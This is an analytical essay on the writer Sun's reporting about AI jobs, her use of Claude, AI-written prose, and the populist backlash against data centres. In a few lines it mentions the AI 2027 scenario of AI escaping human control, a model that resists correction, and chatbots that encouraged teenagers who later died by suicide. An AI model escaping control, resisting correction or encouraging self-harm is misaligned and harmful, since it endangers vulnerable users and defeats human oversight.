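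Marc Andreessen dismissed the idea of a permanent underclass as crazy, and others wrote that AI would create more jobs than ever. Sun answered three of the optimists' arguments in the newsletter. Altman had said that AI should be a tool that helps workers without replacing them. She replied that the same product can do both, and that OpenAI cannot control which use its customers choose. An image generator helps a senior designer try out ideas for a brand, while the company stops hiring a junior designer to illustrate its blog. A growing startup uses a coding agent to build more with its engineers, while a declining firm uses one to lay off half of its own.

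The second argument relies on Jevons paradox, the idea that when something gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that total spending or use rises. Cheaper software could then mean more work for programmers. Sun accepts that demand may grow but doubts that humans will necessarily do the extra work, because AI may learn new tasks faster than people can retrain. For example, she says companies may not need even senior engineers in two years. But this forecast is about coding, the field she warns others not to generalise from, so it doesn't show whether growing demand will protect the jobs of accountants or nurses.

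The third argument, made by the economist Alex Imas and the Times columnist Ezra Klein, is that people will spend more on services where they value dealing with a human being. Klein wrote that using chatbots had given him more to discuss with his doctor, therapist and editor. But when the therapist Sun was seeing doubled the hourly rate, Sun, then a freelancer, stopped going and talked to Claude more. She fears an economy in which many people work as "handmaidens to the super-rich" and use cheap digital substitutes themselves. Her point is that each experience could be typical of people with that income.

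She also compared the United States with China, where she travelled while finishing the essay. Youth unemployment was already high there for reasons unrelated to AI. Her 24-year-old cousin told her young Chinese couldn't find jobs because there were too many people. AI also saves less money where wages are low. An aunt at a state-owned company said two people could now do the work of three, but she didn't expect layoffs, and arbitrators in Beijing had ruled that an employer may not fire someone just because AI can do the job. These examples support Sun's view that policy affects who is harmed by AI, although she notes that Chinese censors suppress economic pessimism, so public calm doesn't prove that people feel secure.

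Sun wrote in the Times that most analysts agreed AI was already affecting young workers in exposed occupations. Later findings are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

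The mass displacement that lab researchers expect has not happened yet. Their forecast covered the next few years, and Amodei's date was 2030, so they may still be right. The Stanford result also fits Sun's more modest forecast that people just starting their careers will suffer first. She likes to quote the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey's warning that "the short run can be a lifetime" for displaced workers.

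### AI in her own work

In *notes on notes (ft. me)*, an April 2025 interview, Sun described doing her research and revision with Claude, ChatGPT and Readwise, an app in which she had saved more than 10,000 passages over seven years. She was less worried than before that AI would take her job as a writer. She said people subscribe to a newsletter for the writer's way of seeing the world and can get information elsewhere.

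Her view of AI changed more when she tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can plan and carry out a software project from a short instruction. In *claude code psychosis*, Sun (2026) describes herself as "embarrassingly nontechnical". Her first task, combining three PDFs, took her half an hour, partly because she couldn't work out how to start the program. She soon used it to build a web app that looked like Windows XP and turned YouTube videos into clean transcripts. She found building things so addictive that she spent more time that week talking to Claude than to her friends.

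The experience left her more "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change nearly everything, but it also made her less productive. She realised that most of her problems were not "software-shaped". She had Claude find text messages she had forgotten to answer, then saw that she hadn't wanted to answer them. Nor could Claude supply the original ideas that make her essays hard to write. Her experience is a small example of why a capable agent may take a long time to change an office. Using Claude also made the problem of AI alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend, feel more real to her. She had given a system she didn't understand access to her whole computer, and she soon stopped reading its requests for permission.

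For The Atlantic, Sun investigated why language models write badly. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, Sun (2026) summarises three reasons: good writing is hard to evaluate, AI companies have other priorities, and writers need experience of real life. She came to think evaluation was the easiest of these problems to solve. One person paid to evaluate AI writing was told to count exclamation marks, but the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty asked literary experts to produce 14 criteria for judging short stories. The experts largely agreed on how to grade the stories, and the models' stories scored worse than the human ones.

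Sun adds that language models graded the stories reliably too, and concludes that a model can already recognise a good story even if it cannot write one. But the paper itself, Chakrabarty and colleagues' *Art or Artifice?* (2023), reported that none of the models' judgements correlated positively with the experts'. Models have improved since then, and Sun has newer evidence from an editor she built by giving Claude her own criteria and samples of her work. It points out where her reporting is thin and no longer tells her to remove slang. She rates it as highly as many human editors she has had, though she needed her own editing experience to set it up.

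Other writers share her low opinion of AI prose. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* cites her article in arguing that models can produce excellent school essays but nothing that feels alive. Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook* reports surprisingly little progress in non-fiction and notes that some of the models best known for their writing are now fairly old. If the companies' priorities are the cause, changing them might improve the models quickly. Sun's third reason is harder to address, at least for reporting, because a model cannot go to a party and notice what people are embarrassed to say. According to Dahl, writing makes Sun smarter and kinder, so she intends to keep doing it even if AI surpasses her, as people kept playing Go after a machine beat the best human player.

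Sun asks Claude whether her drafts are fair to each group. This can catch a careless summary of an opponent's view, but Claude's answer is only a guess at how labour organisers or Republican staffers would react. When a draft is about Anthropic, she is also asking Claude to judge her coverage of its maker.

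## The essays on AI populism and their criticism of the safety community

In February 2026 Sun flew to Washington to learn how people outside the industry were turning AI into a political issue. Over five days of coffees, happy hours and dinners, she especially wanted to meet opponents of AI, whose views differed most from those of her San Francisco circle. In *my week with the AI populists* (2026) she concluded that all the money was on one side and "all the people are on the other".

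### Washington in February

Leading the Future (LTF), a pro-industry political action committee, had $100 million, and few Republicans in Congress wanted to lose that money or the president's support. A smaller committee favoured regulation, but Sun found that even most of its supporters called it "the anti-LTF" because they couldn't remember its name. But the accelerationists knew they had little to offer voters beyond "beat China". Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) found a similar imbalance in July, with technology leaders putting tens of millions of dollars into political committees while local opponents had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions.

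Those opponents had little in common. Sun told Qureshi that they included trade unionists worried about jobs, social conservatives worried about AI companions, environmentalists, and defenders of states' rights who did not want the federal government to override local laws. During her visit, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, held a roundtable with Max Tegmark, who campaigns for a pause in AI development.

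People brought up data centres, the huge buildings of computers that run AI, most often. Sun had seen little wrong with them until she spent a morning in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has roughly one for every two square miles. They whirred and beeped beside gardens, schools and a 300-year-old cemetery. She now understood why people disliked them, though she still thought critics had greatly exaggerated their water use, and she did not want a blanket ban.

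Child safety was the other big issue. Two teenagers, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, which Sun writes had encouraged them. A Republican and a Democratic senator had jointly proposed banning minors from companion chatbots. Many people she met felt they had been fooled by social media and were determined not to be fooled again.

### The attacks and the definition of AI populism

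In April a man threw a Molotov cocktail into Sam Altman's home, and within days two other people shot at his door. Nobody was injured in either attack. In Indiana Ron Gibson, a councilman who had approved a data centre, woke to 13 gunshots and found a note on his doorstep reading "NO DATA CENTERS". In *AI populism's warning shots*, Sun (2026) called the violence horrifying and predicted that AI politics would get much nastier.

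She defined AI populism there as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", and not just as a normal technology. These populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI onto an unwilling public to cut jobs and surveil people. They don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are somewhat safer, because they object to the social change these products represent.

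A safety researcher, by contrast, worries about the technology itself and what a very capable system might do if its goals differ from ours. Proof that a model will always obey its makers would reassure that researcher but might alarm a populist, who distrusts the makers.

Sun's main example does not fit this division neatly. She reports that the 20-year-old who threw the Molotov cocktail had joined an online group run by Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, and had written about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. He had also told his readers that AI executives were "almost nothing like you", a populist complaint. Sun wrote that she didn't know his exact motive, but in August she told the election forecaster Nate Silver, in *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (2026), that worries about existential risk lay behind the attempts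 on Altman's life. If so, the most serious violence in her essay came at least partly from fear of the technology.

Sun also told Qureshi why she thinks anger at AI might turn violent. When American factories automated in the twentieth century, most had unions that could bargain for safer work and for wages that rose with productivity. Few white-collar workers today have anyone to bargain for them if an employer replaces them with AI, so Sun expects some of them to turn to online campaigns or violence. If she is right, stronger unions might make the conflict less dangerous, though her explanation doesn't account for what any particular attacker did.

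### "Because AI"

For years a small group of specialists had dominated AI policy. Sun wrote that people who cared a lot about AI no longer tended to know a lot about it. Josh Hawley, one of the senators behind the chatbot bill, had not tried ChatGPT until the previous December. When Sun returned to Washington in late March, policymakers who had seemed paralysed in February were rushing to draw up plans.

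Sun expected many politicians to use AI to justify things they already wanted, and called "because AI" the new "because China". AI gave Senator Bernie Sanders a new argument for public health insurance and a tax on billionaires, and gave the Pentagon a reason to seek control over private companies whose technology has military uses. She argued that the tactic works because nobody knows how fast AI is moving or where it will lead, so almost any policy can look like a sensible response. She told Qureshi that possible 2028 presidential candidates, including the Democrats Mark Kelly and Ro Khanna, were already announcing ambitious AI plans.

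Sun accepts that some of this opportunism is justified. An old proposal can still suit a new problem, and if AI makes a few people much richer, the case for taxing them gets stronger. But politicians may neglect dangers they didn't already have a plan for, such as a model that resists correction.

### Her criticism of the safety community

Sun thinks people who worked on AI safety should have seen the backlash coming. They spent years trying to convince the country that AI would be enormously powerful and might be catastrophic. She asks why anyone would expect the public, once it believed them, to "meekly accept what's to come."

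Her first complaint is that the community concentrated almost entirely on existential risk and neglected the things most people worry about, such as jobs and mental health. When she told safety people in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effects on labour, they brushed her off. One replied, "I don't worry much about short-term harms." She says this focus left them with a blind spot about "sociopolitical alignment". She does not define the phrase exactly, but uses it for the fit between AI and society. For example, a well-behaved model could still cause unrest if it put millions of people out of work.

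She also criticises how rationalists and effective altruists talk. They value honesty unusually highly, even when it hurts them socially, and apply this standard to everything from quarrels in shared houses to what chief executives tell reporters. Sun respects the honesty but not what she calls their "total disregard for audience". The same truth can be put in several ways, and she thinks they should choose their wording more carefully with so much at stake. Sanders made a popular video largely out of clips of AI executives talking about lost jobs and rogue AI. Ford (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the same history in *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics*, arguing that the industry advertised its products as harmful to ordinary people and is now facing the consequences.

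Sun says only that violence was a foreseeable result of so much alarm, especially of the more inflammatory language. She does not blame the attacks on writing about AI safety or on critical journalism, and she does not say that technical alignment research was a mistake.

Sun bases her complaint about jobs mostly on her own conversations. The people she criticises could reasonably reply that a small field that believes AI might kill everyone will put that risk first, and that economists were already studying employment. But this defence is weaker for anyone who wanted new laws, because laws need public support and few voters think about rogue AI every day.

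Her own reporting shows a drawback to her advice about framing. In Washington, one conservative asked her whether the doomers really cared about children or were only pretending to because talk of extinction hadn't worked. She replied that it was probably some of both. The more strategically safety advocates speak, the more reason potential allies have for this suspicion. She also described Andy Masley, who leads Washington's effective altruists and worries about AI risk. He wrote what she considers the best rebuttal of false claims about ChatGPT's water use. He did so because the claims were wrong, even though rebutting them helped an industry he wants to restrain. This may have annoyed possible allies, but it gives readers more reason to believe him when he says AI is dangerous.

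### Her dealings with safety advocates

Sun has also engaged with the safety community directly. In July 2025 she interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might take over AI research and then escape human control. She doubted some of its predictions but valued the format. A dated story describes particular events, so readers with no technical training can ask which step seems unlikely. When Sun spoke to Silver a year later, he said that *AI 2027* greatly underrates politics, although he credited it with assuming that its fictional version of OpenAI would become very unpopular. He doubted that a society could transform so rapidly while its politics carried on as normal. Sun's essays on populism describe some of the resistance that he thought the scenario had left out.

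She is also protective of safety-minded journalists and policy workers, whose peers mock them and who have less money and support than technical researchers. When she spoke to Qureshi, she still encouraged more people to go into policy, because congressional staff kept telling her that their bosses wanted to act on AI but did not yet know what to do. She advised newcomers to build relationships with unions, environmentalists and other groups that had just begun to work on AI.

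### Allies or a distraction

Safety advocates disagree about whether to follow that advice. Sun told Qureshi that some, including people at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, want alliances with populists. The populists already know legislators and have members to mobilise. People who may never care how a model could deceive its developers might still support AI restrictions to protect their children. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the movement will grow with or without reformers, so reformers should help steer it, even if some of their partners make them uncomfortable.

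Qureshi suggested that populism could be bad for safety because politicians would pursue old goals, protesters would focus on data centres, and people who distrust AI companies would dismiss the companies' warnings. Sun called this "very compelling" and said it would be a "total misallocation of legislative energy" for Congress to focus on data centres' water use. But she also thought noisy public politics might coexist with careful, technical lawmaking.

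Cultural differences also make a coalition harder. Another conservative in Washington told Sun that he was open to one, but that "a social conservative isn't sending their kid to a playdate at the polycule". He was joking about the rationalists' reputation for polyamory; a polycule is a network of people in overlapping romantic relationships. Groups with such differences can still support the same bill, though their alliance may break up once they have to decide what should follow it.

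### The case against steamrolling and the "grand bargain"

Accelerationists hope to build so fast that opposition won't matter. Sun thinks this "steamrolling" will fail. She draws on Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap*, which distinguishes technologies that let people do new things from those that replace workers. The telescope put few people out of work, but the power loom threatened the incomes of hand-loom weavers, who fought it. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, Sun expects them to fight it too. They have less money for lobbying than AI companies, but they can escalate in other ways.

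Sun relayed a counterargument from industry insiders to Silver. A large data centre takes about four years to complete, and a moratorium usually applies only to new projects, so anyone who expects AI to start improving itself within four years can treat the protests as an annoyance. Companies can also build in Canada or Australia. But several of these insiders had planned on Texas as a refuge, and they were rattled when its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a limited pause. The disagreement is partly about timing, because if progress takes longer than the labs expect, voters will have several more elections in which to stop them.

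Sun's alternative is a "grand bargain", a major policy plan that would address the public's worst fears about AI and share out a significant part of the gains. She admits in a footnote that she doesn't know what it would contain, but she has since suggested some possible parts. She half-jokingly told Qureshi that people could get a big gold cheque in the post from Trump and OpenAI, and she hoped that OpenAI's charitable foundation would pay for public goods. She thought medical breakthroughs would help but doubted they would be enough, because the distrust comes from inequality. She also warned that a universal basic income, which many San Francisco researchers look forward to, is very unpopular with Americans, most of whom want to work.

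### What she heard in the Midwest

That summer Sun spent about ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan, where towns were fighting over data centres. Ezra Klein interviewed her about the trip in *The A.I. Revolt Is Here*, a podcast episode released on 4 August. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had just imposed a one-year moratorium on data centre construction, and more than a hundred other moratorium proposals were pending around the country. Klein asked how much people objected to the buildings and how much to AI itself. They also discussed why anyone would build a technology they thought had a 10 or 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Sun told Silver that she had heard people in the industry justify it by saying that a 50 percent chance of living forever outweighs a 20 percent chance of extinction. She objected that most people would refuse this bet, and that Silicon Valley is making it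 for them.

Protesters in the Midwest were angry at their local officials and rarely mentioned AI unless Sun asked. Developers had made towns sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents heard rumours about a project before anyone could tell them the facts. In Saline, Michigan, which has fewer than 3,000 people, the township board voted four to one against a data centre, and the developer sued until the board relented. Even supporters of the projects regretted the secrecy.

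Her essay on the trip, *no data centers in my backyard*, concludes that AI populism "is more about populism than about AI". An earlier Substack essay critical of her, *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, takes a similar view. It quotes her April definition and argues that most people are angry with elites, with AI as one more reason, and are not forming a new worldview with AI as its villain. This is probably right about most people. Sun's definition fits organised campaigners well, but someone can dislike a noisy building and distrust the mayor without having a theory of AI. Sun had always said that the populists' anger came from older grievances, but her interviews suggest that "AI populist" is a poor name for many people in the movement.

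The trip also complicated her grand bargain. When companies promised more jobs or tax revenue, some residents became more suspicious because they saw the promises as bribes. Sun explained this with *thymos*, a Greek word that the political theorist Francis Fukuyama uses for the desire to have one's worth recognised. A secret deal denies people that recognition even if it makes the town richer. A cheque from OpenAI might do the same if the company alone decided the amount. A bargain would probably need to give people some say over AI as well as money, as the factory unions once did. Gradient Flow's *Why Data Centers Became the Face of the AI Backlash* similarly recommends that local projects publish their deals, protect communities from the costs, and show people benefits they can expect to share.

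Some Midwesterners did welcome the boom. Construction unions told Sun that their apprenticeship programmes had doubled in size, although a finished data centre may need only about 50 permanent workers. Semafor's *Progressives' Midwest insurgency is powered by the growing data center backlash* described the same conflict inside the Democratic Party, where unions supported construction that left-wing candidates opposed.

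### The midterms and Congress

In April, Sun predicted that politicians preparing for the 2026 midterms and the 2028 primaries would soon take up AI. StationLM's *Will AI Populism Decide the 2028 Election?* (2026), a summary of an interview she gave in May, ranked AI 29th among voters' priorities but rising faster than any other issue. In August, she told Silver that a data centre could decide the votes of people who lived near one, but elsewhere AI would mainly add to existing anger about corruption and the cost of living. She also expected opposition to become mostly left-wing, since Republicans remain close to business.

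The August primaries fit this fairly well. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reported that William Lawrence, a Democrat in Michigan, had not planned to campaign on data centres until companies proposed four in his district. He beat two candidates who were more moderate than him. Francesca Hong, who ran for governor in Wisconsin, called for a moratorium. She led by 22 points in the polls, according to Silver, but lost the primary by one point.

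The Democrats won the midterms in November. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors worried the result would slow data centre construction. This shows that investors took the backlash against AI seriously, but not that the backlash won the Democrats the election. The party out of power usually gains seats in midterms, and Sun had not expected data centres to decide national races.

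In Congress, the fear that populism would crowd out safety looks exaggerated so far. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. These measures address the safety community's concerns and are hard to explain as old policies with AI as an excuse. Two of the bills come from Democrats, Lori Trahan and Adam Schiff, and the third has one Republican backer, which fits Sun's forecast about the parties. None has become law. Their main provisions deal with dangerous models and do not cover the sharing of AI's profits, which is central to Sun's grand bargain.
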